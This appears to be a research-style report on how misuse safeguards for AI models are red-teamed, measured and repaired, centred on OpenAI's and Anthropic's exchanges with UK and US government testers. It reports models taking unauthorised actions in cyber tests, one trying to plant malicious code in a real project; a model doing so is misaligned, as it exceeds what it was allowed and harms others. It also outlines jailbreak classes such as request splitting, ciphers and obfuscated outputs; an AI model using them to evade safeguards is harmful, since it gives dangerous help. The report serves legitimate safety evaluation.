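# Red Teaming of AI Misuse Safeguards and the Effect of Attacker-Defender Information Sharing on Measured Robustness

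## What are misuse safeguards, and how is their robustness measured?

A misuse safeguard is a measure an AI developer uses to keep users from getting seriously harmful help from a model, such as instructions for a chemical weapon or assistance with a cyberattack. The first safeguard is training the model to decline such requests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper from Google, says this training is not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse, and that developers of the most capable models now routinely add separate systems to monitor the model's inputs and outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) gives the same reason for using multiple layers of safeguards, since any single technique has limits and another should be in place when it fails.

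Developers test the layers by hiring or inviting people to attack them. The attackers report what worked, and the developer fixes those weaknesses. Often the developer has told the attackers a good deal about the defences beforehand. This exchange of information can strengthen the safeguards, but it can also change the test result, on which the developer may base its decision to release a model.

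All of this assumes a hosted model, one that runs on the developer's computers and is reached through a website or a programming interface. Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* that anyone with a copy of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) can retrain it, and that a little retraining is generally enough to break its safeguards.

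### One request through the layers

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer's defences. Suppose a user asks that developer's chatbot how to purify a restricted chemical. An input classifier first checks the prompt. Such a classifier is usually a separate model that flags or blocks harmful text, though a variant that needs less compute detects harmful content from the main model's internal activity. If the classifier flags the prompt, the system rejects it and logs the incident.

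*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic built such classifiers. The researchers listed permitted topics, such as high-school chemistry, and restricted ones, such as purifying restricted chemicals. They had a model generate examples of each and trained the classifiers on them. An input classifier checks only the prompt, so a user who breaks the task into innocuous pieces, or disguises it in a way the training examples did not cover, may get past it. The developer cannot simply make the classifier stricter, because that could block similar questions from chemistry students.

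A prompt that gets through reaches the main model, which the developer has trained to follow a refusal policy, the rules on which requests it must decline. This safeguard is vulnerable because the attacker writes directly to the system that decides whether to refuse, and a cleverly framed prompt can lead the model to treat a forbidden request as acceptable. A model also usually picks its words with some randomness, so a prompt that is refused once may be answered on the next try.

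If the model does answer, an output classifier checks the text. Anthropic's version updated its score at every token (a word or piece of a word) and cut the answer off once the score passed a threshold. An output classifier can miss text in a private code that makes sense only to someone who has read the prompt, so the Anthropic team also trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up such codes. Software faults can also undermine an accurate classifier. During Anthropic's test, one red teamer seemed to have beaten the whole system, but the team found that an error had let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged the output.

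The last layer is offline monitoring, which looks for patterns across many conversations after they have taken place. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes defences that weigh all of a user's past queries and block the account once the evidence of misuse is strong enough. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that suspends suspicious users, then warns them, then bans them, and has a human review the worst cases for a report to the authorities. This can work well against harms that take weeks of help, since a small group of users may account for most of the harmful requests. It does little against a harm that needs only one answer, because the user already has the answer by the time the developer responds. Attackers can also switch accounts, so the hypothetical developer adds identity checks to make it harder for banned users to return.

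How much protection an additional layer provides depends on whether it misses the same harmful requests as the other layers. If two layers each let through 10% of harmful requests, about 1% get past both when their misses are unrelated, but 10% still get through when they miss the same requests, and the second layer adds no protection. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend testing each safeguard both alone and in the full stack. The title of a recent paper, *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), suggests that such overlap occurs in practice.

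### What a red team does

A red team is a group of people, or a set of programs, that attacks a safeguard with permission in order to find its weaknesses. The name came from military war games by way of cybersecurity, according to a summary of a workshop on AI testing by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025). CSET also complains that people use "red-teaming" interchangeably with "capability elicitation", which means testing a system to learn what it can do.

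Capability tests and safeguard tests need different set-ups. Refusals get in the way of a capability test, so the tester would like a model without them, while a safeguard test examines the refusals and classifiers themselves. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, use early versions of a model without mitigations to learn about its capabilities, and later versions with mitigations to find out what still gets through. They add that versions tested before release may lack account enforcement, so such a test can leave out the last layer of safeguards.

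A safeguard test needs an unguarded model for comparison. When an attacker gets a vague or wrong answer, the safeguard may have held, or the model may have been unable to give a better answer even without it. Sharma and colleagues therefore graded each extracted answer against the level of detail an unrestricted model gave. Clymer and colleagues propose a scale from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards).

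CSET notes that a red team can prove that a weakness exists but not that there are none. This limit applies however the test is set up. Any other claim about robustness has to be based on how often, how fast or with how few resources the attackers succeeded.

### Attack success rate

The most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that obtain forbidden help under stated conditions. The rate depends heavily on those conditions. Wang and colleagues give the example of a red team that makes one successful attack and stops, and so reports a 100% success rate. If the team also made 99 failed attacks, it would report 1%, although the model's vulnerabilities would be the same.

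Studies also differ in what they count. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show that many published attack success rates measure the share of harmful requests for which at least one attempt succeeded, rather than the share of attempts that succeeded. They examine a comparison in which one attack method got a single attempt per request and the other got 392, and conclude that the two rates are weak evidence of which method is better.

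The arithmetic is simple. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

Suppose p, the chance that a single try succeeds, is 1%, and each try takes the attacker a minute. The chance of at least one success passes 50% after 69 minutes, reaches about 60% after 90 minutes, and is 98% after 392 tries, or about six and a half hours. A 1% success rate per try therefore doesn't make a safeguard nearly unbreakable, because the attacker may keep trying.

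That calculation assumes that every request has the same 1% chance of success, but real requests differ. If one request in a hundred always gets through and the other 99 never do, the average is still 1%, yet retrying gains the attacker nothing. Chouldechova and colleagues found that this variation matters in practice. When they made a small open model's word choice more random, the average success rate of a single try hardly changed, except at the most extreme settings, but more requests acquired a small chance of success, and the rate over 49 tries rose. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) points to earlier jailbreaking experiments in which the average success rate rose with repeated attempts along a power-law curve. The rate would have risen faster if every request had the same chance of success, so a one-try figure cannot replace the curve.

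Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested whether simply repeating harmful requests, without any jailbreak, would succeed. They gave 50 requests to Llama 2-7B, a small, old open model. With one response per request, their stricter automated judge found no successes. With 100 responses per request, it found success on half of the requests, while an informal manual review put the share at about 42%. The result may not carry over to a guarded commercial system, where repeated harmful requests would be logged and an attacker could be noticed and punished.

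In the same experiments, the measured success rate depended heavily on the judge. Attacks that translated requests into less common languages succeeded 96.0% of the time when a program checked only for the absence of refusal phrases, but 2.7% of the time when a model judged whether the answer was specific and convincing. The researchers read the selected responses for one of the three models and found that 31 of 50 had only translated the request back into English. An attack success rate therefore doesn't measure the attacker's effort or the harm an answer could do, and without a careful judge it may include responses that don't answer the request.

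### Hours to a universal jailbreak

A single harmful answer may matter little for the most serious kinds of misuse, because someone without expertise who wants to produce a weapon needs reliable, detailed answers to a long series of questions. The threat is therefore a universal jailbreak, a reusable method that gets a model to answer all or most harmful requests in a domain. Testers can measure robustness by how much expert time or money it takes to find one.

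The standard example is Anthropic's test, published by Sharma and colleagues in January 2025. The company invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for extracting answers to ten forbidden questions. The team estimated the total effort at about 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody obtained all ten answers with even half the detail an unrestricted model gives. When graders required detail similar to the unrestricted model's, the best result was six out of ten.

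This measure is much closer to what a developer wants to know, but it also has gaps. If nobody finds a universal jailbreak, the hours spent are only a loose lower bound on the effort required, because a thousand people who each give up after three hours have not done the work of one specialist who persists for a year. The headline figure also omits partial successes, such as those six answers, and what happens after a jailbreak is discovered. The first attacker may spend thousands of hours finding a method that later attackers can copy from a web page in minutes.

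### Requests fulfilled per hour of effort

Clymer and colleagues use an intermediate measure. Threat experts write a representative set of harmful requests, each red teamer works through as many as possible, and the developer records the number fulfilled against the time spent. This record captures both partial success and effort, and can later serve as a formal tool called an evasion-cost curve.

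The measure can also include the effect of account bans without stopping the test each time one occurs. The red teamer is told when they would have been banned but keeps working, and the developer adds the time a real attacker would lose getting a new account. A separate red team determines how long that takes.

A single average can still mislead. One attacker might search for 20 hours, find a universal jailbreak, and get ten answers in the next hour, while another might need two hours for each of ten answers. Both average about two hours per request, but the next ten requests would take the first attacker one more hour and the second twenty. The average also depends on which requests are in the set and on whether red teamers may pick the easy ones first, as Clymer and colleagues allow out of caution. To estimate danger from the number of answers, a developer must also estimate how much each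 answer helps an attacker.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Any of these measures can come from a fixed set of attacks or from adaptive ones. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) lists both tests on existing datasets and red teaming as acceptable evidence. In a fixed-set test, the tester runs the same prompts unchanged against every safeguard. These tests are inexpensive and repeatable, so they suit comparisons between versions. In automated tests of this kind, Anthropic found that its improved classifiers blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts held out from training, compared with 14% for the model alone.

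An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs or adjusts against the particular safeguard under test. The attacker tries something, sees what the system blocked, and changes the next attempt. Real attackers can do the same, so a good score on a fixed set of attacks shows only that those known attacks mostly fail. A poor score is more informative, because the attacks worked without being adjusted to the safeguard. Adaptive testing is closer to deployment conditions, but its results vary with the testers' skill, pay and patience, and with what they know.

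### Two flows of information

What red teamers know depends largely on the developer, who shares design details, scores and policies with them. OpenAI's instructions to red teamers may describe the existing safeguards, and red teamers in Clymer and colleagues' scheme learn the grade of every answer they submit. Developers also withhold some information. The AI Security Institute accepts that some details are commercially sensitive and need not go to everyone involved, and Sharma and colleagues left parts of their design out of their published paper for security reasons.

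Attackers, in turn, give defenders their findings, which are successful attacks together with their explanations. Ahmad and colleagues ask red teamers to document the prompt, the response, the type of harm, and how serious it is and why. In tests of OpenAI's image generator DALL-E, red teamers found that a class of visual synonyms got around the ban on sexually explicit pictures, and OpenAI strengthened the safeguard before release. OpenAI also turns red teamers' prompts into automated tests for later models.

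The central difficulty is that developers use the same red-teaming exercise to improve a safeguard and to grade it. CSET holds that "red-teaming does not improve security, it only attempts to measure it", which is true of the attack itself, but developers use the results to make repairs. A score from before the repairs describes a safeguard that the developer no longer runs. If the developer repeats the old attacks after the repairs, a better score may mean only that those attacks have stopped working. Even in Anthropic's test, the estimated 4,720 hours of human attack went into an early prototype that refused many more requests than later versions did. For its more usable successor, Sharma and colleagues give evidence from automated tests.

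## What do attackers and defenders tell each other during testing?

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of how government testers had attacked their misuse safeguards and what the two sides had told each other. These are the two best documented exchanges of this kind. Both involved the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small division of the Commerce Department. The companies gave the testers a good deal of inside access, meaning information or system access that an ordinary attacker would lack.

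### OpenAI and AISI

AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, looking for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the testing as ongoing rather than tied to a single launch. It continued through the July release of ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that can browse the web and run programs, and the August release of the GPT-5 model.

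The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety report OpenAI published with the product, describes several layers of defence. OpenAI trained the model to refuse all requests for help with weapons. A fast classifier then checked whether a conversation concerned biology. If it did, a second model, called the reasoning monitor, classified the content using OpenAI's list of biological threats and determined whether the user could see it. OpenAI also scanned conversations to find users to ban.

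An ordinary attacker sees only the answer or refusal to each request. OpenAI gave AISI its internal policy on biological misuse, which described what the safeguards were supposed to block. AISI's testers could also read the reasoning monitor's chain of thought, which is the text it writes out before reaching a verdict. This could show them why the monitor had blocked one harmful answer and allowed another, which an outsider would have to guess from many attempts.

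OpenAI also supplied prototypes of unreleased safeguards and "helpful-only" models, variants with certain guardrails removed. It switched off some safeguards during testing so that AISI could attack one part of the system at a time. It also switched off account bans so that the testers could keep working after the system detected them.

In each cycle, AISI attacked a prototype and reported its findings, then OpenAI strengthened the safeguards for AISI to attack again. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI's technical staff joined in to work on particular problems. OpenAI also built special test configurations in response to AISI's findings.

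The testers first attacked o3, an earlier OpenAI model, with an older set of safeguards. OpenAI supplied the harmful queries they had to get the model to answer. Over four rounds of attack and repair, AISI found seven universal attacks, all of which also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. In the system card, published at launch on 17 July and before AISI had finished checking the repairs, OpenAI said it had patched all seven and would share the updated system with AISI for further testing.

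By September OpenAI had received more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports from AISI. That figure is compatible with the earlier seven, because it covers a longer period and a vulnerability need not be a universal jailbreak. Some reports led OpenAI to change the product's engineering or its policy enforcement, and others led it to train the classifiers further. AISI also found configuration faults that let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation, so a more accurate classifier would not have helped. OpenAI says testing the product end to end was especially useful for finding such faults.

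According to OpenAI, AISI believes the safeguards "were substantially strengthened over the course of the collaboration". Towards the end, finding a universal attack on the full system took sophisticated techniques and triggered many moderation flags. OpenAI infers that monitoring would probably detect a real attacker who tried to develop such an attack, and that the attacker would eventually lose their account.

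That inference depends partly on account bans, which OpenAI had switched off for AISI. OpenAI tested the bans separately by running two days of traffic from other red teamers, who were attacking ChatGPT agent, through its enforcement process. The process flagged every active red teamer for human review, and staff banned all of their accounts. This is decent evidence that the process catches people who attack the system openly, but weaker evidence that it would catch someone who spreads the work over many accounts or develops an attack on another model where fewer people are watching. Attacks developed on another model can work, since AISI's seven attacks carried over from o3 to ChatGPT agent.

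In the same account, OpenAI describes a shorter exchange with CAISI about a different danger, in which an outsider takes over an agent that somebody else is using. CAISI got early access to ChatGPT agent, which helped its team understand how the system was built, and later attacked the released product. The team found two software vulnerabilities but at first thought OpenAI's other protections made them useless to an attacker. It then combined them with an attack on the AI model itself, which worked about half the time. CAISI reported this immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day. Repairs can be this fast when the two teams already know each other, although a misuse safeguard that needs retraining may take longer to fix.

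### Anthropic, AISI and CAISI

Anthropic worked with both institutes over roughly the year before September 2025. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), each institute tested several versions of the company's Constitutional Classifiers, the input and output filters described in the previous section. They tested these on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release and kept finding weaknesses afterwards.

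The testers had access similar to what OpenAI gave AISI. They received early classifiers and a range of models, from unprotected to fully protected. They could first develop an attack on the unprotected model and then refine it against increasingly strong defences. The unprotected model also served as the standard for scoring extracted answers.

Anthropic also let the testers see the classifiers' scores as they worked. Suppose a classifier blocks everything that scores above 0.5, and a tester's first attempt scores 0.9. The tester rewords it and the score drops to 0.6. An ordinary attacker would see only that both attempts were blocked and might abandon the idea, but the tester can see that the change helped and make more changes like it. Anthropic says the scores let the testers refine their strategies and explore more selectively.

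The company also shared documents covering the design of the safeguards, known weaknesses, and the detailed content policy, including specific prohibited requests and the criteria for judging answers. Testers with this material do not need to rediscover known weaknesses or spend time extracting answers that the policy allows. Anthropic says the testers could aim at the most valuable areas "rather than searching blindly for weaknesses". The two sides had daily communication channels during critical phases, and they often held detailed technical discussions.

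Anthropic's listed findings fall into a few broad classes. In prompt injection attacks, text planted in a conversation made the classifier misinterpret it. Other attacks hid harmful requests with ciphers or substituted characters. The testers also found universal jailbreaks with disguises tailored to Anthropic's particular defences, as one would expect from people who had read the design. One universal jailbreak encoded harmful exchanges so well that Anthropic restructured the safeguards rather than patching the single weakness.

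The institutes also built programs that improve attacks automatically. One program gradually revised a fairly ineffective jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic described this finding as recent and said it was using it to improve the safeguards, so at least one of the listed weaknesses was probably still being fixed when the account was published.

The institutes also commented on Anthropic's reasoning, questioning what evidence the company needed for its claims about threats, how it monitored deployed models and how quickly it could respond to a new attack. A red team that only submitted successful jailbreaks would have little opportunity to raise these points.

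Anthropic's account shows that the testers found serious weaknesses and that the company changed its safeguards in response. But it doesn't give the number of findings, rounds or hours, so we can't tell from it how much harder the safeguards became to break.

### Bug bounties and one-off tests

In most outside testing, attackers and defenders tell each other less. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI launched a bug bounty, a scheme that rewards outsiders for reporting weaknesses. It was open to researchers OpenAI had invited or whose applications it had accepted. Each researcher tries to get through a "ladder" of several steps with a single jailbreak strategy and, if it works, submits it to OpenAI, which can then repair the weakness. As OpenAI describes it, the scheme does not involve showing researchers the monitor's reasoning or meeting them every week.

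Anthropic says bounties also produce many varied reports from a wide pool of people, while expert teams are better at finding subtle weaknesses that take deep technical knowledge. Bounty hunters are also in a position closer to a real attacker's, because they have to work out the defences for themselves.

OpenAI's expert red teaming of ChatGPT agent fell somewhere in between. Sixteen people with doctorates relevant to biosafety attacked an early version through the ordinary web interface. OpenAI gave them scoring guides based on its analysis of how someone might build a biological weapon, and they tried to score as high as possible. They submitted 179 conversations and considered 110 of them unsafe. They thought the others were safe but worth a second look, including 25 in which the model had been too reluctant to answer. Reports of excessive reluctance help a developer tighten its safeguards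 without turning away legitimate biologists.

Only 16 of the 179 submissions scored above OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk. For each, OpenAI either fixed the weakness or decided, after reading the conversation, that its policy allowed the content. Some apparently successful attacks may therefore have been disagreements about what the policy allowed. Testers who have the policy text can settle these before they start.

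A one-off test by an outside organisation can be even shorter and still produce advice about a system's design. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, spent 40 hours over two weeks testing ChatGPT agent. It found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which got past some but not all layers of defence, and judged the product more resistant to biological jailbreaks than comparable models it had tested. It also warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, so an attacker who defeated this monitoring might defeat the whole system.

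The difference between FAR.AI's three partial vulnerabilities and AISI's seven universal attacks is poor evidence for the effect of inside access, because AISI started on an older model with older safeguards, worked through four rounds, and may have spent far more time. OpenAI puts its other safeguard testing at more than 5,000 hours across three campaigns but gives no figure for AISI. The seven attacks also don't show how an outsider would have fared, since OpenAI says AISI's access let it find some failures that would be much harder for malicious users to encounter.

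### Whose account is it?

Nearly all of these details come from the developers. On the day the two companies published their posts, the AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirmed that the work was voluntary and that both companies had provided in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of the safeguards. It gave no results and referred readers to the companies' posts, so AISI's favourable judgement of OpenAI's safeguards reached the public in OpenAI's words. AISI is unlikely to have referred readers to an account it thought badly wrong, so the referral is some evidence that OpenAI's account is accurate, but outsiders still can't check the judgement.

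The most useful figure missing from both companies' accounts is the effort AISI needed to find a universal jailbreak at the start and at the end of testing. OpenAI mentions "a large number" of moderation flags without giving the number. Both sides have some reason to speak well of the work, since each company wants to show that its product is safe and AISI hopes to get access to the next model.

In a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express in May 2026, Xander Davies, who leads an AISI red team, gave a rare tester's account of what happens after his team reports a problem: "They try to fix it, report something back to us." His team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. The exchange was therefore still going on, and AISI's testers could still get past the safeguards. The six-hour figure can't be compared with the 2025 results, though,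 because it covers one kind of harmful answer, while the 2025 work sought universal jailbreaks in biology.

According to the same report, AISI's researchers receive no information about how the leading models are trained, and AISI shares much of its research only with certain companies and government agencies. This keeps working attacks away from people who might use them, but leaves the public dependent on what the developers choose to say.

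### Access in 2026

AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI relies on the companies' goodwill and that changing this would require legislation. The arrangement could change quickly, as became clear in September 2026.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without giving AISI access beforehand. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Anthropic said only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. Ticong (2026) notes in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that this explanation is incomplete, because Anthropic had similarly restricted the previous version,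 Mythos 5, and AISI had tested it anyway.

Testing itself had also put some strain on relations. A few weeks earlier, AISI had reported that models took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 cybersecurity test runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and disabled the developer's cyber safeguards. In one case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project, but a human rejected it. Anthropic then paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened its controls. Nobody has shown that these events led to the decision on Mythos 5.1, but they do show that inside access carries its own risks, because a tester who removes a safeguard must contain the model some other way.

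Ticong also explains that if AISI starts testing Mythos 5.1 after the launch, it could still find weaknesses, but too late for the developer to change the safeguards before anybody uses the model. Most of the repairs in the OpenAI exchange were made before release.

The problem soon spread beyond one model. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US authorities had reviewed them. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and officials wanted to make sure that US systems were secure before partners received the models. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* notes that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Earlier that month,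 AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, had told a parliamentary committee that the institute still saw some of the most capable models before release and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days. On 12 October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models and testing their safeguards. He named Google's Gemini 4 Argon but did not list all the others. He also warned that a country that depends on foreign technology must be realistic about how long any such arrangement will last, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

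Later that month the British government announced a further £120 million for AISI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The funding can pay for more testers, but it doesn't require companies to give them anything to test. On 30 November, according to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, the prime minister asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, but he didn't require them to do either.

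AISI's partner in the US government, CAISI, has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. If US agencies review models before AISI does, outsiders may learn little about what the US agencies found.

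The latest evidence of AISI's access is a test of GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, which the institute published on 1 December. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that both models broke into a simulated company network in every completed run. Their safeguards were off because the test measured what the models could do. AISI can evidently still obtain OpenAI's most capable models without safeguards. The test doesn't show whether AISI still has access to the monitor's reasoning and the policy text, or still holds weekly meetings with OpenAI, as it did in 2025.

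## How does a reported attack lead to a better classifier or refusal policy?

Blocking the exact attack a red team reports is easy but does little good, because the attacker can reword it and try again. The developer needs a change that stops all similar attacks without refusing many more legitimate requests.

### From finding to repair

The developer first reproduces the attack, because it may have succeeded by chance or the grader may have misjudged the answer. In Anthropic's 2025 test of its Constitutional Classifiers, Sharma and colleagues found that the highest-scoring reports came mostly from exploiting the grading. Some red teamers reworded a harmful question until it looked innocent, and others drew out very long answers that scored points for their length. Training a classifier to block all of these transcripts might make it block ordinary chemistry too.

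Once the attack works reliably, the developer looks for its cause. The written policy may not have covered the subject, or the classifier may have misread a disguised request. Sometimes the classifier worked but the surrounding software failed, as with the extra tokens in Anthropic's test and the configuration faults that government testers found at OpenAI.

If the classifier did misread the request, one transcript is too little to train on, so the developer generates variants. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, call this "jailbreak proliferation". They gave a language model one successful attack and had it summarise the strategy, then write new attacks in the same style for other harmful requests. They made 1,000 attempts per strategy. Some of the resulting prompts asked for something harmless. If a developer labels such prompts as attacks, the classifier may learn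 to block innocent users.

The developer then retrains the classifier on the attacks and variants, mixed with ordinary requests so that it learns to tell them apart. Peng and colleagues used about 5,000 or 6,000 attacks, depending on the model they were protecting, and an equal number of benign prompts. Developers can also train the main model on attacks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, describes this "adversarial training" as a loop in which developers search for inputs that defeat the model and then train on them, but also describes it as insufficient on its own. If the policy caused the failure, the developer rewrites the rule before retraining anything.

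Defenders next check for false refusals, because a safeguard can appear much improved when it has only become stricter. Sharma and colleagues set limits on false refusals before choosing blocking thresholds. For example, they allowed at most 0.5 percentage points of extra false refusals on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats. Among the thresholds that met the limits, they chose those that caught the most attacks.

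The last few weaknesses can be the hardest to remove without side effects. *ARES* (2026) describes an automated system that attacks a language model and repairs it. In a second round of attacks after the repair, its rate of discovering vulnerabilities fell from 63.5% to 4.3%. Many of the remaining failures involved requests on which people could reasonably disagree, and the researchers warn that training these away typically makes a model refuse far too much. The 4.3% also covers only the attacks that the project's own red-teaming could find.

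Finally, the developer reruns old findings, including those from earlier repairs, because training a classifier on new attacks can make it worse at what it handled before. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) updated two classifiers on new jailbreaks, then tested them on the kind of data they were originally trained on. One scored 85% and the other 80% on a measure that combines missed attacks with false alarms. In *RvB* (2026), though, one program attacked and another repaired over several rounds, and the later classifiers did better even against the earliest attacks.

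Passing this regression test shows little more than that the known attacks fail. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) reports an example from ordinary software, in which an AI attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds where an AI defender had changed the code. In one round, a test confirmed that the original attack no longer worked, but the attacker read the patch and found a way around it. Users of a hosted chatbot can't read the classifier's code, so we can infer little about chatbots from that proportion. But they can still probe a repaired safeguard and adjust their attacks.

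### Four depths of repair

The shallowest repair blocks one attack, for instance with a filter that matches a particular text pattern. It is quick, but it depends on wording that an attacker can change. Peng and colleagues tested automatically written text filters. With one example of each attack strategy, the filters cut the success rate of further attacks using those strategies more than fifteenfold. When the researchers altered the strategies, the filters lost much more of their effect than a retrained classifier did.

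Training on variants of a reported attack is a more general fix, because the classifier can learn what the attacks have in common. After government testers hid harmful requests with ciphers and substituted characters, Anthropic improved its detection, aiming to recognise disguised content in any encoding. This kind of fix suits attacks that disguise a known type of harmful request in a new way.

A reported attack doesn't help much when the policy doesn't yet cover the harm itself. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a classifier in commercial use that its developers updated over six rounds. They tested it on six threats that emerged along the way: three new jailbreak techniques and three harmful subjects the classifier hadn't covered. For an uncovered subject, the developer has to decide on a rule and write it down. Anthropic's system makes such changes fairly easy because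 the team can edit its "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted topics, and generate new examples. When Sharma and colleagues noticed weaknesses during development, they could adapt the classifiers without collecting new data by hand. They also greatly expanded the list of permitted subjects to reduce false refusals.

The most fundamental fix is to change the architecture, meaning which models check the conversation and what each can see. More training can't fix a classifier that lacks the information it needs, such as an output classifier that can't see the prompt in which an attacker set up a private code. Changing the architecture might stop many attacks that nobody has reported, but it also creates a new system, and earlier red-teaming hours provide little evidence of how well that system resists attack.

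### Constitutional Classifiers in January 2025

In early experiments, Sharma and colleagues trained the main model not to respond to attacks that red teamers had found. The training did not reliably generalize to other settings, such as from ordinary text to computer code, which is partly why Anthropic turned to classifiers.

The team instead produced variants before anyone reported an attack. It translated and paraphrased its model-written examples, added known jailbreak techniques to them, and used another program to generate further attacks. Adding more kinds of transformation generally improved the classifiers.

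The prototype then withstood the 4,720-hour bounty test described earlier. About 183 active participants submitted 113 reports and earned a total of $95,000. In nine of the reports, the model answered more than six of the ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

The prototype achieved the strong result but refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot. A later version focused on chemical weapons raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

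The team also replayed a tenth of the bounty prompts against different combinations of safeguards. With refusal training alone, 14% of the attacks succeeded. Adding an input classifier reduced this to 2%, and an output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. Improved classifiers, trained for the same subjects, did better. But Sharma and colleagues cautioned that nobody had designed those attacks against the improved system, so its score may not represent its robustness.

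### What later findings changed

Anthropic continued testing, including a public challenge in February 2025, and its researchers identified two classes of attack that got past the separate input and output classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls one class reconstruction attacks. The attacker splits a harmful request into innocent-looking fragments, which the model reassembles after they pass the input classifier. The other class, output obfuscation, disguises the answer, sometimes so that only someone who has read the prompt could understand it. The 2025 team had relied on the input classifier to catch such disguises and had not given the output classifier the prompt.

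These attacks also made the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but two attacks reduced this to 32.3% and 49%. The gap worried the researchers because it suggests that someone could find another attack that reduces accuracy less.

Their fix was an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt as the model writes. Fragments that look harmless in a prompt often become suspicious once the model starts putting them together, and a coded answer is easier to recognise beside the prompt that defined the code. The team used its existing type of input classifier for this job, with no special training. The extra context may not account for the whole improvement, because the new classifier was also a larger model than the output classifier it replaced.

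The exchange classifier increased the computation used by the safeguards by half, and the next changes were mainly meant to reduce it. In a two-stage system, a classifier that needs little computation checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a better classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because a flag leads to a second check, not a refusal. The researchers also used the attacks in their internal red-teaming collections to set the first classifier's threshold, choosing one that would flag the vast majority of them.

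In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a small detector that reads the main model's internal activity. It needs almost no extra computation because the main model has already done most of the work. It also tends to make different mistakes from a separate classifier, which may explain why the probe and a small classifier together outperformed two separate classifiers. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the system bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores.

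### How Anthropic tested the new classifiers

Red teamers tried to get each version to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model graded every answer against a rubric, a checklist built from an unguarded model's answers. An answer passed if it scored at least half as many points as an unguarded model's. An attack counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it produced passing answers to at least six of the eight questions.

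Because some versions received far more attacks than others, the researchers divided the number of high-risk vulnerabilities by the number of queries. They left out users whose queries the classifiers refused no more than 5% of the time, as these people might have been using the free access for something else. The following figures come from Cunningham and colleagues:

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Production traffic refused | Computing cost (first system = 100) |
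|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

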